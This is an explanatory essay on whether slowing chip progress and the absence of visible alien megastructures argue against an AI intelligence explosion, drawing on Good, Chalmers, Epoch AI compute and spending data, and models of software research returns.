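# Whether the end of Moore's law and the absence of visible galactic-scale computation argue against an intelligence explosion

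## What are the two arguments against an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid, accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that AI systems cause by improving AI. Writers who expect one usually expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Two arguments against this expectation come from the semiconductor industry and astronomy. The first is that computer chips are ceasing to improve as they once did, and an explosion would need them to keep improving. The second is that if machines could become so powerful, some older civilisation would have built them long ago, and telescopes would show the results.

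### Good's machine that designs machines

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

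Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already sketched the process in more engineering detail. Engineers would begin with a machine that had the inborn potential of a small lizard. With a far larger budget they would build the equivalent of a human baby, and with a little more money the equivalent of the baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good's explosion was therefore partly an explosion of hardware from the start, and in the 1965 paper too the machine can improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". The 1962 article dates the process to 1978, and a footnote defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that had happened in any science. Good also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it does not.

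In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later argued that the crucial step is what he called the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, as in one of Chalmers's examples, the machines keep improving forever without ever rising more than about 21% above their starting level.

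Good's short passage is mostly about whether the process begins. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, read it in this way, and asked separately how big, how long and how fast an explosion would have to be to deserve the name. Later writers on both sides have kept these matters apart or at least named them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, take up in turn whether AI progress would accelerate, how far it could go before it met physical limits and how fast it could eventually become. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, builds speed and distance into the definition of the view under attack, on which self-improving machines "quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

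The three claims are that an intelligence explosion can start, that it would be fast, and that it would go far beyond human intelligence. Chalmers's structural obstacles match these claims fairly well, although he does not group them this way. Humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, in which case the explosion would not start. Returns might diminish, which would slow or stall the process. Or intelligence might have an upper limit not far above the human level, in which case even a fast explosion would soon end.

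One of these claims can be true while another is false, as a comparison with nuclear physics shows. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes the first human-made chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and colleagues set off in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. A reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A reaction that starts can therefore grow quickly or slowly, and neither the fact that it starts nor its speed determines how much energy the pile can release in total, which depends on how much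 uranium it contains.

Yudkowsky applies k to intelligence, where it measures how much new ability an AI gains by reinvesting the ability it has. A k below 1 gives a "fizzle", a k slightly above 1 gives a "combustion" in which economic growth gradually speeds up, and a k well above 1 gives an intelligence explosion. How fast the growth must be to count as an explosion is partly a matter of taste. Loosemore would count even a century-long climb as an explosion of sorts if it ended with machines making discoveries a thousand times faster than people do.

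### The hardware argument

In 1965, the same year as Good's paper, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years instead. This became Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that carry out its logic) doubles about every two years at little extra cost. That rate is equivalent to growth of 41% a year, or 32-fold in a decade. Despite its name, Moore's law describes a trend in the chip industry that no law of nature guarantees.

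Moore's law is about transistors, whereas AI developers care about compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run AI. They count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers can get more compute by using better chips or buying more of them. They also talk about effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a laboratory doubles its stock of chips and finds a training method that gets the same result with a third of the operations, its effective compute grows sixfold.

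The hardware argument then runs as follows.

1. Growth in computing power is ending.
2. An intelligence explosion needs that growth.
3. So no intelligence explosion will occur, or it will be slow or small.

People give both physical and economic reasons for the claim that growth is ending. The physical argument is old, and believers in superintelligence accept it too. Bostrom relied on Moore's law for his forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, but granted that the law must eventually fail because physics limits how densely matter can store and process information. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding predicts that the law will end within a few years. He sees this as a reason to doubt that economic growth will speed up greatly, since information technology has driven so much of recent growth. On the economic side, the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*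 of Thorstad's paper cites an estimate that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued over that period only because the industry put vastly more money and labour into them.

Dettmers, a professor who has studied how few bits per number an AI model can run on, makes a recent and much blunter version of the argument in a December 2025 post titled *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever humans can.) The post focuses on GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. A chip also has to fetch the data it calculates with, and smaller transistors help far less with fetching than with calculating, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Dettmers argues that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then manufacturers have added one-time improvements,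 such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number, and Dettmers thinks these have run out as well.

One reason an intelligence explosion might need ever more computing power is that progress in AI takes steadily more resources. Dettmers holds that in any field linear progress takes exponentially growing resources. For years GPUs also improved exponentially, which offset this growth, so roughly linear spending bought linear progress. As a hypothetical example, suppose each step in ability takes ten times the compute of the step before. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a developer with a fixed budget can afford a new step about every six and a half years. If it stops doubling, each step costs ten times as much as the last, and the developer soon can't afford the next one. Dettmers expected this kind of scaling to last one or two more years.

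Another answer is that the hardware argument applies most directly to forecasts that extrapolate a hardware trend. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster but no better than before. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines as able as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. (Chalmers notes that physics would cut the series short, but sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the limit.) This reasoning fails if the doublings stop. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, so anyone using the hardware argument against Good's version has to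 show that better designs also depend on better chips.

The argument, if it works, weakens one of the three claims, depending on what an explosion needs growth in computing power for. If AI cannot become good enough at AI research without far more compute than the world will ever have, an explosion never starts. If an explosion can start on existing chips but each further improvement takes more computing power than the last, the argument weakens the claim about speed. If an explosion starts and proceeds quickly but runs out of hardware at a modest level of capability, the argument weakens only the claim about reach.

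### The sky argument

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked some colleagues where everybody was, and they understood him to mean extraterrestrials. The Milky Way has more than a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. A ship travelling at one per cent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Yet no one has confirmed any sign of technology beyond Earth. People often call this Fermi's paradox, though it is a paradox only for those who expected to find extraterrestrials.

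One such sign might be a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures much of its light, which astronomers elsewhere might notice. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation commands the energy supply of a planet, a Type II civilisation that of a star, and a Type III civilisation that of a galaxy. A common convention puts Type I at 10^16 watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts and humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13, so humanity is about three orders of magnitude short of Type I and thirteen short of Type II. To reach Type II, a civilisation would have to build a Dyson sphere around its star.

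The economist Robin Hanson gave Fermi's question its most influential modern form in a 1998 essay. Dead matter must pass through many steps to become a civilisation that spreads through space, including the first cells and the first multicellular organisms. Since the space near Earth looks dead, Hanson reasoned, any given piece of dead matter must have an "astronomically low chance" of completing every step. He called whatever makes the chance so low the Great Filter. According to the entry on LessWrong, an online forum, the filter might lie in humanity's past, perhaps in the origin of life, or in its future. How long each past step took is a poor guide to where the filter is. Hanson compares the steps to a row of locks that someone has an hour to pick by trial and error. Among the rare people who open them all in time, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken about as long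 as one that normally takes ten.

The sky argument applies the same observation to AI.

1. Many civilisations have had time to build superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence would expand through space on a scale that astronomers could see, unless something stopped its growth.
3. Astronomers see nothing of the kind.
4. So superintelligence is very hard or impossible to build, or its growth stops early.

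Stuart Armstrong and Alexander Kruel, who have both written on the risks of AI, have each discussed a version of this argument. The online essay *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* makes the case for it plainly, starting from two rules of thumb. The "Copernican" rule is that humanity is nothing special, so whatever can happen on Earth has probably happened in countless other places. The other rule is that trends on graphs tend to continue. If the trend of AI continues until machines take over a planet and use it for their own ends, sooner or later a planet or a star starts to behave strangely, growing very bright or very dim, or vanishing. Nobody has seen that. Human energy use has grown by about seven orders of magnitude so far, and the essay concludes that, unless humanity is unique after all, growth will hit some limit within the next five to seven orders of magnitude. Its author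 does not claim to know what that limit might be.

Suppose that N civilisations had time to build superintelligence and are close enough to observe, that a share s of them succeeded, and that a share v of the resulting superintelligences expanded visibly. Astronomers should then expect to see N × s × v expanding superintelligences. They see none, so the product is unlikely to be much larger than one. If N is a million, s × v is therefore unlikely to be more than a few in a million. If nothing stops a superintelligence from growing, v is close to one, so s must be tiny and hardly any civilisation ever builds one. If building one is easy, v must be tiny, and almost every superintelligence stops growing while it is still too small to see.

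A tiny s would count against the claim that an explosion can start, or at least that it can reach superintelligence. But the argument would apply equally to a superintelligence that people had built slowly over centuries without an explosion. It also provides no evidence about how fast an explosion would be, because one that took a week and one that took a thousand years would look alike from another star ten billion years into the life of a galaxy.

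A tiny v would count against only the upper end of the claim about reach. Loosemore had in mind machines a hundred or a thousand times as capable as people. The sky argument includes no estimate of how much energy such machines would need. If they needed much less than the output of a star, an explosion of that size could run to completion without changing anything a distant astronomer would see.

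## Has Moore's law ended, and has computing power for AI stopped growing?

The hardware argument assumes that growth in computing power is ending. Whether that is true depends on what one measures, because people use "Moore's law" for at least five trends: the number of transistors on a given area of silicon, the cost of each transistor, the speed of a chip's clock, the energy an operation takes, and the amount of calculation a dollar buys. Until the mid-2000s all five improved together. Since then they have diverged, so people who look at different trends can disagree about whether Moore's law still holds. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, called it dead in September 2022 when explaining why new chips cost so much, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, held that it was alive because he was counting transistors.

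### Smaller transistors stopped running cooler

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained why shrinking transistors improved chips so much. The power that a working transistor uses is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of steps the chip takes per second. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size, each transistor takes up about half the area. The capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, the designers can lower the voltage by the same factor, and the clock can run about 1.4 times faster. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half the power it did before. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them faster while using about the same power.

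This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, transistors never switch off completely and constantly leak current. If the voltage stays fixed in the calculation above, each transistor uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Even if the clock speed stayed the same, the chip would give off 1.4 times the heat.

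Designers responded mainly by giving up on faster clocks. Intel's Pentium ran at 100 megahertz in 1994 and its Pentium 4 at 3,800 in 2004, a 38-fold increase. By 2024, Intel's fastest desktop processor peaked at 6,200 megahertz, a less than twofold increase in twenty years.

Energy per operation has kept falling, though more slowly. While Dennard scaling held, chips doubled their energy efficiency about every 18 months. For leading AI chips, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years. (Epoch AI is a research group that measures trends in AI. The same page also puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year, which would mean a doubling every two years. Its example falls in between: Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much calculation per watt as the A100 from 2020.)

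### Density now rises by a few per cent a year

Moore wrote about transistor density, which has lagged behind his forecast since around 2010. The best guide to the next few years is the roadmap of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC plans to start production with its A14 process in 2028, about three years after its N2 process, and promises logic circuits more than 20% denser than N2's. At the pace of Moore's law, they would be 2.8 times as dense.

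The steps around A14 are even smaller. TSMC (2026) says A14's successor, A13, will fit the same circuits into 6% less area. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, A13 will enter production in 2029, a cheaper upgrade of N2 will increase density by 2–3%, and another process, A16, has been delayed to 2027. Together, A14 and A13 would raise density by about 28% in four years, whereas Moore's law would quadruple it. The power figures are better. TSMC says A14 will use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed.

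Density gains have slowed partly because transistors leak more current as they shrink. Current flows through a channel, and a gate beside the channel turns it on and off. As the channel gets shorter, the gate becomes less able to block the current. To reduce the leakage, manufacturers first wrapped the gate around three sides of the channel and are now wrapping it around all four, but each redesign makes production harder. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and the cost of such tools doubles about every four years.

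The cost per transistor is the hardest of the five trends to check, because manufacturers do not publish their costs. But a density gain of 20% leaves little room for the cost per transistor to fall. If a silicon wafer costs 20% more to process with A14 than with N2, each transistor will cost the same as before.

Each doubling of density has also taken more research than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of the estimate of falling research productivity that critics of the intelligence explosion cite. They took the research spending of chip companies and divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. By 2014 it took about 18 times as many of them to double chip density as in the early 1970s. That means the industry had to double its research effort every ten years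 or so just to keep density doubling every two. Some of the research had other aims, such as saving power, so the figure may overstate the decline. It is still strong evidence that the easy gains went first, and the roadmaps since then suggest that even growing effort no longer keeps up the old pace. (AI might add to that effort by helping to design chips.)

### A dollar still buys more calculation

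The premise is largely right about transistor density and clock speed, but it is wrong about how much computation AI developers can buy, which matters most to them. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

Much of this came from specialisation. An ordinary processor uses much of its circuitry to control which instructions run next, whereas a GPU uses most of its circuitry for arithmetic and does thousands of similar calculations at once. This suits AI models, which consist mainly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Newer AI chips also have circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step.

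AI developers also gained speed by using shorter numbers. They found that their models work well with less precise arithmetic, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do per second. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so it makes a chip about eight times as fast. This is a one-time gain, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits. Dettmers, who made the blunt version of the hardware argument in 2025, was right on this point.

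Dettmers also held that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018, but sales data contradict this. Epoch AI calculated the performance per dollar of the AI chips that customers bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. By this measure, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought about 3.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an A100 two years earlier. The average barely moved until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the 49% rate depends heavily on one change of generation. The older trend, a doubling every 2.5 years or 32% a year, is probably a safer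 guide.

These figures also use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Dettmers's main complaint was that chips spend their time waiting for data, which peak speeds ignore. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) illustrates the problem with Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. To write each new token (a word or part of a word), the rack has to read the whole 500-gigabyte model from memory, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits are idle for nearly all of that time. Operators get around this by serving many users with each reading, and with about 870 users the arithmetic takes as long as the reading.

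When Epoch AI fitted this calculation to real test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed, so they do spend time waiting for memory. But manufacturers have been adding faster, more expensive memory, and Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory speed of the world's AI chips has been growing 4.1-fold a year, faster than their arithmetic speed. In a test with the model Qwen3.5, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* measured 12 times as much work per dollar on Nvidia's B300 as on the H100 from 2022. Part of that gain came from using 4-bit numbers on the B300 and 8-bit numbers on the H100.

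Because the work divides so well among chips, developers can also connect more of them. The largest data centre in September 2024, Colossus 1, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while a steady Moore's law would account for growth of only 41% a year.

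### Splitting a year's growth

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Josh You estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI's earlier estimates were higher, at about 3.3-fold a year, because they included that surge. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, from which the company had booked no sales by July.

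The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, has grown faster than compute. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li compares that 4.6-fold growth with a 2.6-fold rise in compute over the same year. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which are especially good at running agents. Agent capacity may be more relevant to the hardware argument than compute, because an intelligence explosion would involve a great many AI researchers running at once.

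The table compares the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 to show how much of the growth comes from better chips and how much from buying more of them. It uses Epoch AI's published estimates for each type of chip and counts compute in H100s, so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

| | July–September 2024 | July–September 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold, in H100s | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.9× |
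| Number of chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2× |
| Compute per chip, in H100s | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.4× |
| Spending on chips, in 2025 dollars | $32 billion | $51 billion | 1.6× |
| Rated power of the chips | 1.1 gigawatts | 2.1 gigawatts | 2.0× |

(The last two rows leave out an early Amazon chip, for which Epoch AI has no price or power figure.)

Total compute is the number of chips times the compute per chip. That year the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.2 and the compute per chip by 2.4, so by this count most of the growth came from better chips. But chips differ in how much silicon they contain. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times as much computation as an H100, costs about 1.5 times as much and draws 1.7 times the power. By Nvidia's specifications, it has 208 billion transistors to the H100's 80 billion, mostly because it consists of two large pieces of silicon where the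 H100 has one. Each piece has only 30% more transistors than the H100, so a B200 buyer is largely buying more silicon in a single package.

Money gives a fairer split. Spending rose 1.6-fold that year, so the compute that each dollar bought nearly doubled. That was an unusually good year, since it included the switch to Blackwell. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's data show spending up about 16-fold and performance per dollar up 2.5-fold. Sixteen-fold is four doublings and 2.5-fold is about one and a third, so money supplied three quarters of the growth. (The true share is slightly lower, as the 2023 data omit some manufacturers.)

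More recent growth at Google also came mostly from making more chips. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful.

### How long can spending keep growing?

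The hardware argument is therefore stronger if it is based on the limits of spending rather than the end of Moore's law. AI companies have been making up for slow progress in transistor density by spending more, and nobody can increase spending 16-fold every three years for long.

By a rough calculation, compute sold could conceivably keep growing at its present rate of 2.5-fold a year until about 2030, but not until 2035 unless AI has made the economy far larger by then. Buyers spent about $196 billion in 2025 on the chips in Epoch AI's data. To sustain that growth, spending must rise 1.7-fold a year if performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, or 1.9-fold if it improves by 32%. Annual spending would then be between $2.6 trillion and $4.8 trillion by 2030, or roughly 2% to 4% of world output, not counting buildings or electricity. By 2035 it would be at least a quarter of world output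 and perhaps nearly all of it.

Financing may become a problem sooner. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have paid for most of their data centres with cash from their businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed their combined capital spending on course to exceed that cash in the third quarter of the year. They could then still borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings, but they would depend on investors who expect AI to pay off.

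So far there are good reasons to expect at least some of the growth in AI computing power to continue. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. It calls these estimates highly uncertain because they rely on figures such as Google's token counts, which don't show the size of the model that produced each token. If the estimates are even roughly right, chips will stay scarce and their owners will be able to charge more for their use, which makes further investment easier to finance.

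Electricity demand grows along with spending on chips. Epoch AI points out that computation per watt has risen about as fast as computation per dollar, so each dollar spent on chips still adds roughly the same number of watts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation, a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips because it also runs cooling, networks and other equipment. Including this equipment, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 needed about 4 gigawatts, the output of four large nuclear reactors. If power kept pace with the spending in the calculation above, the chips sold in 2030 alone would need some 200 to 400 gigawatts. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

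Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency forecasts $4 trillion in spending by 2030, with power grids as the main bottleneck. At recent growth rates, the chips alone would cost more than that. If power use doubles in four years and chips continue to become 29% to 40% more efficient each year, the compute in operation would grow five- to eightfold, compared with 39-fold if it grew 2.5-fold a year. The forecast thus implies that growth will slow to about 1.6-fold a year. The forecast may be too low, because data centre owners can build their own power plants instead of waiting for the grid, but those also take time to build.

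Limited factory capacity can also hold back the supply of AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, is the most expensive part of an AI chip and was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Three companies make nearly all of it. An executive at one of them, Micron, said the gap between supply and demand was the worst in 25 years in the industry. Unlike the physical limits on small transistors, a shortage like this ends when companies build more factories, although that takes years.

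Residents can stop a data centre even where there is enough money and electricity to build and run it. In the United States, many have organised against new sites, often because they expect higher electricity bills or worry about water. When a town refuses permission, the builder usually goes elsewhere, so local opposition seems more likely to delay construction than to cap the world's supply of compute. That would change if whole states or countries began to refuse.

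Even if spending stopped growing, the compute sold each year would still rise as fast as performance per dollar, which has grown 32% to 49% a year. Moore's law at its height gave 41% a year. With density rising by only 20% in three years, most future growth in performance per dollar would have to come from better chip designs, faster memory and perhaps lower prices. Prices do have some room to fall. Google gets about two and a half times the average performance per dollar from one of its own chips, the TPU v6e, in part because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. But avoiding that margin gives a buyer a one-time gain, not continuing growth.

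## Can an intelligence explosion happen without faster chips?

Buyers cannot increase their spending on chips forever, so the supply of compute will eventually grow more slowly than it does now. This would prevent an intelligence explosion only if an explosion needs growing compute, which is the other premise of the hardware argument. The philosopher David Thorstad goes further, doubting that AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate for long, whatever happens to chips.

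### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish go first, and every catch after that takes longer. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. The chip industry needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going. Thorstad expects AI research to go the same way even if machines do it, because the remaining ideas don't become easier to find when the researcher is a machine. He grants that this may not matter much for the next few steps, but even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

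Bottlenecks could also limit self-improvement. If programmers can speed up the steps that take nine tenths of an algorithm's running time, but not the rest, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster. Thorstad thinks slow processes such as supplying energy, mining materials and building factories will limit self-improvement as a whole in the same way.

Thorstad also cites chess and Go, where computing power grew exponentially while the programs' Elo ratings rose only linearly. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites believers in an explosion to supply a better measure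 of intelligence. The problem mostly doesn't arise in the economic models below, where AI is measured by how much research it can do.

Magnus Vinding's argument from the end of Moore's law is about growth in the whole economy. It may be right, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies, where only AI research would have to speed up.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI, one of which doesn't involve chips. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a model after training. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each chip gets better. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials, so the number of chips grows.

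| Feedback loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% |

The odds are rough judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data on how their staff do that work.

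The end of Moore's law would not necessarily stop even the loops that involve chips. In the production loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so the number of chips can keep doubling even if chips never improve. But each round takes years and requires extensive physical automation. The software loop is a better test of whether an intelligence explosion needs faster chips, because it could run without any new chips.

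### Software that improves itself on fixed chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from the moment when AI can do every task in AI research, and they then hold the stock of chips constant.

In the simplest example, the chips can run one machine researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two machine researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two machines need three months to write six papers, and four machines need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers instead, two machines write them in a month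 and a half, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second case the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

The returns to software research, r, capture this balance in a single number. They are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (A new ability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to research as running twice as many copies would.) To double efficiency once, cumulative effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled. So the time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

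2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1, this equals 1 and software improves at a steady exponential rate. The table shows what happens when r is above or below 1, assuming the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
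| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter | 6 months |

At an r of 1.2, research productivity still falls steeply, as Thorstad predicts. The eleventh doubling takes about 320 times as much research as the first. But by then the same chips can run about 1,000 times as many machine researchers, so the doubling takes less than a third as long as the first did. An explosion can therefore happen despite diminishing returns, if they are mild enough.

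Moore's law, Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns, had an r of about 5, since chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and colleagues find a similar figure for the amount of calculation a dollar buys. If chips had been able to do the research that improved them, those returns would have been more than enough for an explosion. (The small density gains that chipmakers now plan suggest a much lower r today.)

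Taken literally, the formula absurdly implies that infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months at an r of 1.2. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Similarly, r has to fall towards zero as software approaches the best that any program could do on the given chips. But progress can be fast at first even when r is low. At an r of 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months.

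### Is r above 1?

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare the rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of researchers. They rely most on computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get about 4, because the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. They advise readers not to trust this last figure much.

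These numbers mostly leave out progress that makes models more capable rather than more efficient, and improvements that developers make after the main training run. With both included, Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years when compute was growing fast, and some of the progress may have come from the extra compute. To allow for fixed chips, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes both an explosion and a fizzle.

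Newer estimates are a little higher but no more conclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but in two of them the 90% interval includes values below 1. The underlying study measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each area, so its estimates depend on how broadly each area is defined.

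In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start with the figure for computer vision and adjust it step by step, arriving at a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes it possible to train more capable models | 2.8 |
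| Developers improve models after training as well | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as the easy gains run out | 1.2 |

Each of these adjustments involves guesswork, and several are large enough to change the conclusion. For example, the doubling in the second row rests on small experiments with toy models and on studies of how much people's productivity increases with ability. Without that doubling, the remaining adjustments give an r of about 0.6. The estimate is too uncertain to justify confidence that r is above or below 1.

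### A jump in speed, then a gentle acceleration

The simple formula also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. They don't, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same computers. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the exponent by a number p, which makes the factor 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Their median assumptions imply a p of about 0.3. Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but more gently. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last instead of 11% less. For the pace to rise tenfold at that rate, software would have to double 66 times, an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden think there is room for only 6 to 16.

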